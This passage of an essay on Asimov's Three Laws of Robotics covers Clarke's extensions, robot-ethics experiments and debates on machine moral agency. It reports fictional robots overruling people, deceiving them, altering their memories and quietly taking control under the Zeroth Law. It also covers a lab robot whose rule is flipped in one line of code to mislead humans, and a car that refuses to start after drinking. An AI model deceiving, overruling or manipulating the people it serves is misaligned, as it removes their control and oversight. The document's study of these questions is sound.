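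### The surgeon's first cut

Tolerating some risk of injury would not allow a robot to perform surgery, because cutting the patient is certain to injure them. Goodall borrows an example from Wallach and Allen, two writers on machine ethics, in which a robot cannot begin a life-saving operation because the First Law forbids it to make the first incision. The law's inaction clause also forbids it to let the patient die. Ranking the laws doesn't resolve the conflict, because the ban on injury and the duty to rescue are both part of the First Law.

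Letting the robot choose the lesser harm, as Robbie did with Gloria and the tractor, resolves the conflict for a single patient, since a wound that heals is better than death. But the robot also needs a way to identify which trades between harms are wrong. Clarke describes a fatally ill person who agrees to die at once so that surgeons can use their organs to save several others. Killing the patient would save more lives, but most people would also ask whether the patient really consented, and whether a doctor may kill one patient for the benefit of others. The First Law covers neither question. Clarke's practical solution is to keep robots out of the operating theatre.

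Asimov's robots mostly resolve conflicts by comparing how many people would be harmed. The machines in "The Evitable Conflict" may harm a person only to save a greater number. In ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him," robots "go by numbers" because judging people's talent or usefulness to society would take too long. Clarke observes that the First Law, as worded, does not even provide for a single terrorist who threatens many lives. A robot would break the law either by injuring the terrorist or by allowing many others to come to harm.

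### Harming people for the good of humanity

If a robot may harm one person to save several, the same reasoning can easily be extended to harming a few people for the sake of everyone. Under the First Law alone, a robot would have to protect an individual even if this put humanity's survival at risk, but the Zeroth Law allows it to harm that person to protect humanity.

But a robot cannot see an injury to humanity the way it can see a broken arm. In *Robots and Empire*, a human roboticist raises this objection as soon as a robot states the Zeroth Law, asking, "Can you point to humanity?" The robot later suggests that one could detect the "hum" of the whole population's mental activity. Clarke wonders whether robots that learn to reason about such abstractions will inevitably become good at sophistry. Another objection in the novel is that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties,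 whereas the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to individuals is also a matter of probability, but he agrees that harm to groups is far harder to estimate. Giskard, the first robot to act on the Zeroth Law, cannot be sure that it has chosen rightly, and the uncertainty destroys its brain.

Strict priority would make the Zeroth Law even more dangerous. Because it outranks the First Law, a robot would have to injure someone whenever doing so reduced the risk to humanity, even by one in a billion. Nearly any action might raise or lower that risk a little, so the ban on injuring individuals would hardly ever decide what the robot did. The robot would also disobey orders to stop, because orders rank below both laws.

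Asimov's robots overruled people for their own good even before the Zeroth Law. In "Reason" (1941), a robot keeps two engineers out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam steadier than they can. The machines that manage the economy in "The Evitable Conflict" make deliberate mistakes so that people will believe they are still needed. Clarke argues that the Zeroth Law encouraged this paternalism. The robots adopt the law because they think they can deal with the problems it raises better than anyone else. One robot can read and alter minds, and the laws would let it erase people's memories of this power because the knowledge would alarm them. Eventually the robots decide that choosing between groups of humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape" them.

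The people in these later novels live in peace but stagnate. Clarke acknowledges that Asimov does not present robot rule as an inevitable result of the Zeroth Law, but thinks Asimov's robot takeover differs from those of earlier writers only in that the robots do not need force. Asimov had written the original laws to get away from stories about robots turning on people, but the Zeroth Law, which he added to fix them, led him back to a quieter version of such a story.

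### Nine rules instead of three

Clarke also looked for rules that Asimov's robots seem to follow although none of the laws states them. Added to the revised laws of 1985, they make a set of nine:

| Rule, in Clarke's order | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Meta-law: do not act unless the laws govern your actions | To stop a faulty robot before it does harm |
| Do not harm humanity or let it come to harm | Asimov's Zeroth Law |
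| Do not harm a human being or let one come to harm | Asimov's First Law |
| Obey human beings | Asimov's Second Law |
| Obey robots placed above you | To let one robot supervise others |
| Protect robots placed above you | To keep the supervisor working |
| Protect yourself | Asimov's Third Law |
| Perform the duties you were programmed for | To spare people from repeating every instruction |
| Procreation law: do not help to make a robot that the laws do not govern | To keep robots from building lawless ones |

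The meta-law comes from a remark in Asimov's first robot story that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. Clarke argues that this would require a controller that detects any possible breach and then reports it or shuts the robot down. He suspects that building one would strain the technology and perhaps logic itself. Shutting down can also be unsafe, for example if the robot is carrying a patient.

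A robot's new duty to do its job ranks below its duty to protect itself. Under strict priority, a window-cleaning robot would therefore never climb a ladder on its own initiative, because it might fall. It would need a direct order, which the new duty was supposed to make unnecessary. The rules about supervisors also leave open who supervises the robot at the top. Clarke notes that successful human institutions do not give anyone unreviewable final authority, and he doubts that a simple chain of command would be enough for robots.

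Three laws make three pairs that can conflict, and nine rules make 36. A designer would have to check that the ranking gives an acceptable answer for every pair, and would still have to deal with conflicts within each rule. Clarke admits that even his extended set would not always make robots behave properly, and concludes that the repairs gradually destroyed the simplicity that made the original laws attractive. He says laws for real robots would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, and people would have to settle them through a political process. He expects this to produce "fuzzy generalities" rather than a specification that anyone could program.

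## What happened when researchers built robots that follow the laws?

Clarke expected laws for real robots to be too vague to program. A few research groups have programmed Asimov's laws anyway, on a small scale. They mostly chose the laws as a simple and familiar test case, and did not recommend them for real products. Each group replaced "harm" with something a computer could check, such as whether a file still existed or how far someone was from a hole, and none of them settled what the word means.

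### A program that must not lose your files

An early attempt concerned software rather than physical robots. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a "softbot", a program that carries out orders on a computer. Its owner tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

A softbot of this kind relies on a planner, which puts together a list of actions that will achieve a goal. Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of constraint. A dont-disturb constraint forbids every step of the plan to make some condition *C* false. A restore constraint lets the plan make *C* false for a while, provided that *C* is true again at the end. If *W*₀ is the state of the world when the order arrives, *Wⱼ* the state after step *j* and *Wₙ* the state after the last step, the definitions come to this:

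- dont-disturb(*C*): if *C* is true in *W*₀, it is true in every *Wⱼ*.
- restore(*C*): if *C* is true in *W*₀, it is true in *Wₙ*, unless the order itself requires *C* to be false.

For the full disk, *C* could be the condition that each document is on the disk or on a backup tape. Before the planner adds an action, it compares the action's effects with every constraint. Deleting a paper that is not on tape would make *C* false. The planner can copy the paper to tape before deleting it, or look for another way to free space. If neither works, it refuses the order. Restore constraints suit smaller matters. For example, a softbot may uncompress a file to print it, but it should compress the file again afterwards.

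The dont-disturb constraint outranks the owner's orders, which outrank the restore constraint. Weld and Etzioni split Asimov's "harm" into damage serious enough to justify disobedience and mess that the agent should clean up if it can. This partly answers Welsh's complaint that the First Law treats an insult like a beating, although two grades of harm are still very few.

Both constraints take the existing state of the world as their starting point, so the agent never has to repair earlier damage. It can therefore satisfy every dont-disturb constraint by doing nothing, which means these constraints cannot contradict each other. The two drowning swimmers would create no conflict for such an agent, but only because it has no duty to save either of them.

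Weld and Etzioni considered adding the inaction clause. Each constraint would then name the people whose actions it covers, so that the softbot could also stop Sam from deleting his own files. But the softbot does not know what Sam is trying to do, and it might tidy up while he is still working. They also guessed that users would find such vigilance "extremely annoying". Worse, the softbot might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. They left the clause out and listed it among the open problems.

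The method also assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect. These assumptions are workable for files on one person's disk, but not for a kitchen with people in it. Someone also still has to write down each *C*. The planner protects documents because its owner listed them, and it would delete the family photographs if nobody had mentioned them.

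### Trying out actions in a simulation

Weld and Etzioni had thought about scoring every outcome instead, but they worried that an agent looking for the best plan might have to examine all of them. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory later took the scoring route and kept it manageable by comparing only a few dozen actions at a time. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a consequence engine, a module that simulates the results of possible actions and vetoes or ranks them. It works in four steps:

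1. The engine takes a set of actions that the robot could perform next.
2. It simulates each action, using a simple model of the robot, the people nearby and their surroundings to predict where everyone will end up.
3. It scores the danger to each of them, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.
4. It applies a rule to the scores and tells the robot's ordinary controller which actions remain.

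The rule has two branches. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is about to walk into a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Move ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Move straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
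| Move ahead and right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Two of the actions keep the robot perfectly safe but let the human fall in, so the rule selects the collision. Robbie made the same kind of choice when he knocked the breath out of Gloria, but here the researchers had rated the severity of each harm in advance.

An article on Robohub describes the engine as a governor that runs beside the controller and rules out actions. In the table, though, it rules out every action but one, which in effect decides what the robot does. This early version took no orders, so it left out the Second Law. Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that the robot "appears to implement" the First and Third Laws, and added that he did not claim it was ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept.

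### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small mobile robots. One robot, called A after Asimov, used the engine, and another, called H, stood in for a human. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. A motion-tracking system gave A the position of everything in the arena. Twice a second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions A could take. A could rescue H only by driving into its path, so that H's obstacle avoidance turned it aside.

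The physical robot used a total score for each action instead of the two-branch rule. The score combined a pull towards A's destination with a stronger pull towards anyone in danger. This is closer to the competing pushes in Speedy's brain than to strict priority.

With no one else in the arena, A drove round the hole every time. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route, turned H away and then went on to its destination. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved both of them three times (9%), only one 16 times and neither 14 times, so it rescued at least one about 58% of the time.

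Winfield and colleagues show one of the failures in detail. The engine rated the two rescues equally, and A attempted both at once and was too late for both. It then turned round and carried on to its destination. Rutkin (2014) reported the experiment for New Scientist in *Ethical trap*, and the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Developing the First Law of Robotics* attributes all 14 failures to time the robot wasted "fretting over its decision". Winfield and colleagues say only that the robot dithered in the run they show, and do not give a cause for each of the others.

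The researchers do explain the successes, which surprised them. The robots never started from exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. These small differences sometimes broke the tie between the two rescues, because the engine detected one stand-in's danger before the other's and A went to that one. If A finished early enough, it could also reach the second.

Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whose life matters more, but a weaker one for letting the robot switch back and forth between rescues. The engine started over every half second with no memory of its last choice. A robot that stuck with whichever rescue it had begun would probably have saved somebody in most runs, and sticking to a rescue implies nothing about the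 worth of the person left behind. The random choice that Asimov gave his later robots would have had the same effect.

### Adding orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built all three laws into a NAO, a small humanoid robot. A second NAO stood in for the human. The researchers declared one of the arena's two tables dangerous. The stand-in could walk to a table and could tell the robot aloud to go to one. About once a second, the robot worked out where the stand-in was heading from the direction of its gaze. The robot then simulated up to five moves: going to either table, or stepping into the stand-in's path at one of three points.

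The laws became numbers. For both the human and the robot, safety depended on the predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Obeying an order scored +1, disobeying one scored −1, and without an order the score was 0. If an action would leave the human's safety at 0.75 or lower, the action's score depended only on that safety. Above 0.75, the robot ignored human safety and combined its own safety with the obedience score. Obedience carried enough weight that no gain in the robot's own safety could make up for disobeying.

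Vanderelst and Winfield ran four tests. In the first, the robot started towards the dangerous table without being ordered there, then turned to the safe one. When the human ordered it to the dangerous table, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot stepped in the way, although this took it closer to the dangerous table than the human got. In the last test, the human ordered the robot to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot disobeyed at first and stopped the human, then carried out the order once the danger had passed.

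All four results agree with the ranking of the laws, but the conflicts were mild. In the last test the robot only had to delay carrying out the order, and it never had to choose permanently between obeying and rescuing. No test required the robot to stand on the dangerous spot itself to save someone. The First Law would demand such a rescue, but the published scoring would not have favoured it. With no order in force, the rescue would earn the robot at most its own safety score of about 0.08, and leaving the human on the same spot would also earn 0.08.

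In this set-up, the robot also did not have to work out what counts as harm, a human or an order. Overhead cameras tracked reflective markers on each robot's helmet, the designers had chosen the danger, and the only orders were two fixed sentences. The robot was programmed to expect the human to walk in a straight line and stop when something came within half a metre, but a real person might walk round it.

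### One line of code

The same kind of robot can do harm with the same skills. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a guessing game with two buttons on the floor. One button brought a reward and the other a penalty. The robot knew which was which, and the stand-in for the human did not. The robot could go to either button, point at either one, or do nothing. It predicted where both players would end up and gave each a score *q* that rose with the player's distance from the wrong button. A single line of code then decided which score mattered:

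- ethical robot: *q* = *q*(human)
- competitive robot: *q* = *q*(robot)
- aggressive robot: *q* = −*q*(human)

The ethical robot did nothing while the human walked towards the correct button, but waved its arms towards that button if the human chose the wrong one. The competitive robot ignored the human and went straight for the reward. The aggressive robot pointed the human to the wrong button if they were heading for the correct one, and otherwise let them carry on. It gained nothing by this, since it never went to the correct button itself.

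Asimov's robots have the laws in their circuits, but the ethical rule in Vanderelst and Winfield's robot is one line of code that anyone with access can change. The researchers considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could run, but they doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that governments must prevent it through regulation.

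They also claim that without such regulation, work on ethical robots will make robotic malpractice more likely. The experiment supports this claim less well. It shows that a robot able to protect people's interests can easily be made to work against them, but a manufacturer who wanted an aggressive robot could write the prediction software without any help from ethicists. An honest mistake may be the greater worry, because one wrong minus sign would make the helpful robot harmful, and programmers often get signs wrong.

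### What a proof can establish

Four successful tests show only what a robot did in those four situations. Model checking determines whether a stated property holds in every course a program could take. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

The researchers could not check the e-pucks directly, because a physical arena has infinitely many possible states. They rebuilt the scene as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that they also rebuilt the engine, converting its numerical scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. The proofs therefore apply to a simplified version of the program that drove the e-pucks.

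Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its destination. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help. They did prove the narrower claim that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. One of the two humans was always safe, while the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot had no preference between them, but its first move always took it to a far corner, which happened to put the hole in the way.

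They then tested the engine without an arena. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falling into the hole, the human colliding with something, the robot falling into the hole, and the robot colliding with something. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine chose an action that would put a human in the hole, every other action would have done so too, which the scoring in the NAO robot did not guarantee.

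The drawback was a rigid ranking in which any bad outcome for a human outweighed any bad outcome for the robot, so the robot would have to accept its own destruction to spare someone a slight bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that a robot might reasonably come a little too close to a person to save itself. The engine also looked only one action ahead, so the robot could move into a position where every remaining option was bad, and the proof would still hold.

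Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, returned to real NAO robots and wrote all three laws as explicit rules. The rules run in a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that chooses actions by applying rules to its stored beliefs, long-term goals and current goals. A person can read the rule behind any choice, and a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box keeps the evidence. The researchers also added a module that proposes rescues, because the inaction clause requires the robot to help people in danger. A layer that can only veto actions cannot meet that requirement if the ordinary controller never proposes a rescue.

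In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe how they checked these rules. They gave the agent two or three possible tasks and, under each law, let any task be better than, worse than or as good as any other. The model checker searched every combination and confirmed, for example, that the agent chose a task that broke the Third Law only when all the other tasks broke the First or the Second.

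Bremner and colleagues argue that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but one can show that it acts "for the right reasons". Here, that means it applies its rules to whatever it believes. Asimov's robot that serves the poisoned milk would meet this standard, because it believes the milk is harmless. So would the Solarian robots, which believe that a stranger with a foreign accent is not human.

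Dennis and Fisher accept this limit and give an example from their own work where the beliefs were correct and the rules were at fault. They were programming a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic ethics that forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Then they simulated a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights counted as a bad effect and were also the means of escape, so the principle forbade turning them on, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

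The designers did not foresee this, although the model was only a few lines long. Dennis and Fisher argue that the people affected by such a system could easily have approved it too, so their approval is not enough to show that the rules are right. A proof that the program applied the principle correctly would also have succeeded. They therefore recommend also checking that the system gives the expected answer in a situation where people already agree on what it should be. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate in a fire, day or night. The team that built the system could not agree on how to repair it, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards listing the lights' electricity use as a separate effect, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

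## Does a law addressed to a robot treat it as a moral agent?

When Bremner and colleagues claim that their robot acts "for the right reasons", they describe it in words people normally use for one another. Many critics think the Three Laws involve a similar mistake, which they consider more serious than vague terms or conflicting rules. They object that a law telling a robot what it may not do treats the robot as a moral agent. A moral agent, such as an adult human, can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does.

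### People as the subjects of the law

*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) rejects Asimov's laws mainly because they tell robots how to behave "as if they were people", when the humans who design and use robots should be "the actual subjects of any law". It also considers the laws unworkable. Boden, Bryson and colleagues drafted their principles in September 2010, when two British research councils brought them together to discuss robots in the real world.

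In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a member of the group, applies the objection to each law. She argues that a robot cannot kill anyone because it is not a responsible party, though a person can kill with it. She finds the same fault in the Second Law, because "even the notion of obeying implied moral agency". She also objects that the Third Law requires a robot to protect itself when robots have no selves. Her concern was practical, because the academics at the meeting had all seen people become confused about what robots are, and they feared that companies and governments would exploit this confusion. For example, the manufacturer of a badly built robot that crashed through someone's wall might try to blame the robot, though nobody would accept that excuse for a car.

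Murphy and Woods thought the biggest problem with the First Law was that it makes the robot responsible for safety. They judged moral agency by how people answer to each other. A moral agent must personally explain its decisions when asked, and expect consequences if the explanation is poor. Bremner and colleagues' robot can help explain its decisions, because its recorder keeps the evidence behind each choice, but it faces no consequences for a poor explanation. After an accident, Murphy and Woods expect people to treat the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

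### Four grades of ethical robot

These are good reasons to deny that robots are moral agents, but they don't show that the laws treat them as moral agents. Engineers often write rules whose grammatical subject is a machine. If a rule says "A lift door must not close on a passenger", the manufacturer has to comply by fitting a sensor, and the door doesn't need to understand the rule. Obedience doesn't prove moral agency either, since a dog can obey an order to sit without anybody holding it morally responsible.

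The laws imply different things about a robot depending on how one reads them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four grades of ethical agent, each suited to a different reading. The last column of this table applies his grades to the laws.

| Grade | What defines it | Moor's example | What the Three Laws would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions do good or harm, intended or not | A watch that helps its owner keep appointments | A test of results, such as whether anyone got hurt |
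| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safeguards into it | A cash machine that limits daily withdrawals | A product standard for the manufacturer to meet |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | Asimov's robots | Rules that the robot applies itself |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts about things) | A normal adult human | A law in the ordinary sense, which the robot could break and answer for |

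Boden and colleagues' objection is strongest if the laws require a full ethical agent. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, classes Asimov's robots one grade lower, because they consult their principles before acting but need not be conscious or free. Asimov's comparison with a knife suggests the still lower grade of implicit agent. But an implicit agent could not follow the inaction clause, because no designer can build in a separate safeguard against every way someone might come to harm. Full ethical agency doesn't fit well either, because the robots' circuits prevent them from breaking the laws.

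The laws therefore require a robot that can apply rules, but not one that deserves blame. Boden and colleagues are still right to reject them as public policy, because someone has to decide what a robot counts as harm, where it may work and when to switch it off, and the Three Laws give that person no duties.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is blurred. Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, draws it according to who does the ethical reasoning: the designers of an implicit agent follow a principle and build limits into the machine, while an explicit agent can itself use a principle to judge a dilemma it has never met. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, which stopped its human companion whenever a safety score fell too low, fits either description. Moor accepted that the difference may be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit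 agent might just act as if it had principles.

He thought acting "as if" was good enough. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he recommended describing complex machines as though they had beliefs and goals, because this is often the easiest way to predict their behaviour. Someone can say that a word processor corrects a word because it "believes" the spelling is wrong, without supposing that it believes anything. Bryson worries that such talk, though harmless when people are predicting what a robot will do next, can mislead them when they are deciding who should pay for the damage.

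Other philosophers disagree over the word "agent". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. Brey (2014) calls devices with moral effects "moral factors" instead. Beavers, however, as summarised in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, counts anything that does the right thing as a moral agent, whatever makes it do so, and puts responsible moral agents in a separate category.

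### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also separate moral agency from responsibility. They call something an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: it and its environment act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

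Floridi and Sanders consider an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, treating patients in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, choose between courses of action and revise their methods based on earlier results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a program, but an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the observer counts one as a moral agent, the other must count too.

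They consider the program accountable, meaning that it is the source of a good or bad action, but not responsible, because responsibility brings praise and blame, which they grant make no sense for software. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes a growing trend since their paper to separate moral agency from responsibility in this way.

The weak point is that whether something counts as an agent depends on how much the observer can see, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Their example is a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses the machine's move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the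 machine made. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win. Anyone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine change how it plays, so they would call it adaptive and count it as an agent. Anyone who can also see the boxes and the instructions finds a fixed procedure for moving beads, so they would not count the machine as an agent.

By the same reasoning, a spam filter could be an agent for its users until the company published its code. Floridi and Sanders accept that agency is relative to a level of abstraction, but deny that every level is equally good for every purpose. The level that includes the code seems better for finding out why a machine hurt someone, and it also shows the programmers' decisions.

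*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that Floridi and Sanders give "agency" a new, narrower meaning without explaining why anyone should adopt it. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that even accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, because it is rational to praise or punish only someone who can feel things like pride and shame. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, considers the reply that behaving like a moral agent is enough to be one. She doubts that engineers will ever build an algorithm that fully matches human moral behaviour, and holds that algorithms without feelings are neither autonomous nor accountable. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* sets a similar requirement for acting for the right reasons. If an agent must consciously experience its situation to do this, Bremner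 and colleagues' robot does not qualify, however closely it follows its rules.

Floridi and Sanders can avoid some of these criticisms by dropping the word "accountable" and saying only that the program did the harm. That would leave open a question that *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises, which is whether the designer of a program that rewrites itself is still responsible for what the program does. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

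Wallach and Allen make a more practical case for moral machines that does not depend on a definition of agency. Engineers cannot foresee every situation a capable robot will meet, and some of the unforeseen ones will involve a risk of harm. The robot will do something in each of them, even if it only stands still, so it needs some way to detect what is morally at stake, whether or not it is conscious. Murphy and Woods use Wallach and Allen's term "functional morality" for a machine's capacity to make moral decisions itself, and say Asimov's laws assume this capacity. They contrast it with operational morality, which links a robot's behaviour to the decisions of the people who make, deploy and handle it.

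### Moral machines or safe ones?

Allen and Wallach call artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reply that a machine can work in a life-and-death setting without making moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. It informs the operator, who still makes the decision. People could choose to let the machine decide, but that choice is not inevitable.

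Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the argument that robots need ethics to avoid hurting people. People already make dangerous machines safer by putting guards on lawnmowers and keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. They say engineers who want to prevent injury should call the result a safe robot, because calling it "moral" encourages buyers to believe that it cares about them. They also argue that a robot doesn't need ethics just because it is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, but it only plays Go, so its unexpected moves hurt no one. They add that it is inconsistent to expect people to trust robots while arguing that robots need ethics because nobody can predict them.

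Some proponents of moral robots hope that such robots would refuse to let people misuse them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a refusal could do harm, as when a woman tries to drive away from a violent partner after a few drinks and her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They also doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than people, since there is no agreed standard for measuring this. People who handed over their moral decisions, they add, might lose the skill of making them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically until proponents offer better reasons for them.

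Moor had already answered part of this case. He agreed that competence is not enough, since someone might rightly prefer to choose her own food even if a robot would choose well. But he suggested that a robot might one day distribute disaster aid more competently and fairly than people did after Hurricane Katrina, when the relief effort was badly coordinated. In his view, the robot wouldn't need a perfect theory of ethics, since people make acceptable decisions without one, and experts could judge it by the reasons it gave. He compared it to a chess program, which plays well without consciousness or free will. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that the comparison is less helpful for judging the result, because moral dilemmas often don't end in a win or a loss as chess games do.

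Anderson would begin with machines that only advise people. Such a machine could ask the user for facts it lacked and leave the decision to the user when experts disagreed. It would be less prone than most people to abandon a principle because of emotion. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's example of the emergency operator fits this plan well, although Anderson's eventual goal is a machine that acts on its own.

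The advice to limit where robots work is sound for a Go program or a lawnmower, but it is hard to follow with a household robot that takes spoken orders. Suppose its owner falls and asks it not to tell her daughter, and the daughter then phones to ask how she is. A safety guard or sensor can't determine what the robot should say. Its makers could decide in advance that it must always pass such questions to the owner, and perhaps they should. But even to follow that rule, the robot would have to recognise a conflict between privacy and safety in a conversation nobody had planned. It would need this ability even though calling it "moral" may well mislead buyers.

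### Andrew and the bullies

The objection so far has been that the laws credit the robot with too much moral agency. Anderson argues that they may also give it too little moral standing. A being has moral standing if its interests count in their own right when others decide how to act. A baby has moral standing without being a moral agent, and a robot could too.

She takes her example from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew is a household robot with a gift for woodcarving. He earns money from his work and persuades a court to grant him his freedom, but he still has to follow the Three Laws. On his way to the library, some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. Under the laws, he can't refuse or risk hurting them. A member of the family he once served arrives in time to stop them.

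Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing, so Anderson tests Andrew against several of their answers. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer ask whether a being can suffer, and Andrew quivers when he realises that he cannot protect himself. Kant asks whether it is conscious of itself, and Andrew refers to himself as a robot when he persuades a reluctant robot surgeon that the ban on harming humans doesn't prevent the surgeon from operating on him. Michael Tooley asks whether a being can want the thing it would have a right to, and Andrew tells the court that he wishes to be free. Anderson concludes that Andrew passes most of the tests, if not all, and that laws that make him a slave are immoral.

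Tibor Machan proposes a further test of moral standing, under which a being has rights only if others can expect it to behave morally. If he is right, anyone who treats a robot as a full moral agent must also grant it rights, which the Three Laws ignore. Anderson suspects that Machan's test is too strict, because young children have rights before they have duties.

A real robot would be harder to judge than Andrew, because a sceptic could answer that someone had programmed it to say whatever it said about its feelings. Anderson therefore adds a second argument, which assumes that robots have no moral standing. Kant thought that people owe nothing directly to animals but should still not mistreat them, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". By this reasoning, laws that let bullies dismantle a robot could lead them to treat people badly too, and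 the danger grows the more the robot resembles a human. Kant's argument would still allow people to use robots for their own purposes, as he allowed them to use animals. Anderson concludes that the Three Laws are unsatisfactory whether or not robots have moral standing.

The first argument is stronger. The second depends on a claim about human psychology, and her evidence is that the bullies in the story go on to insult Andrew's rescuer, but they may have been unpleasant to everyone. Even if cruelty to robots hardens people, the laws would not necessarily have to change. Kant's rule against cruelty binds the dog's owner, and a legislature could likewise forbid people to torment robots without giving the robots a right to refuse. A manufacturer could also build robots that, like some in Asimov's later novels, need a good reason before they destroy themselves. Neither change would be enough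 for Andrew if he has moral standing, because he would still have to obey every other order.

### Robots to which nobody owes anything

Bryson accepts that enslaving a person would be wrong, and she uses this as a reason not to build robots like Andrew. Her 2008 paper "Robots should be slaves" argues that someone will make and own every commercial robot, and owning persons is unethical, so nobody should make a robot that is a person. Because manufacturers decide what goes into a robot, she argues, they are obliged to build robots to which people owe nothing. She isn't proposing to take rights away from person-like robots that already exist, although her title sounds like the view that Anderson attacks.

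She suggests backing up robots' minds and mass-producing their bodies, so that the owner of a smashed robot could load the backup into a new body. Making it obvious that a robot is a machine would also weaken Anderson's second argument, which is strongest for robots that resemble people. The argument would keep some force, since cruelty to an obvious machine might still harden the person who practises it.

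Bryson's proposal is easier to carry out than Anderson's, because a company can decline to give a robot human-like wants more easily than a court can decide whether it has them. But the company would still have to tell whether its robot has such wants or can suffer. Bryson says it might be possible to build a robot that suffers, and that doing so would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. A company can test brakes, but Anderson found no reliable test for suffering in a machine, so the company might unintentionally build a robot that suffers. Bryson's rule would then be too late to protect that robot. The rule also has to be addressed to people, because a robot cannot obey a rule against its own construction.

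## What did the professional codes put in place of the laws?

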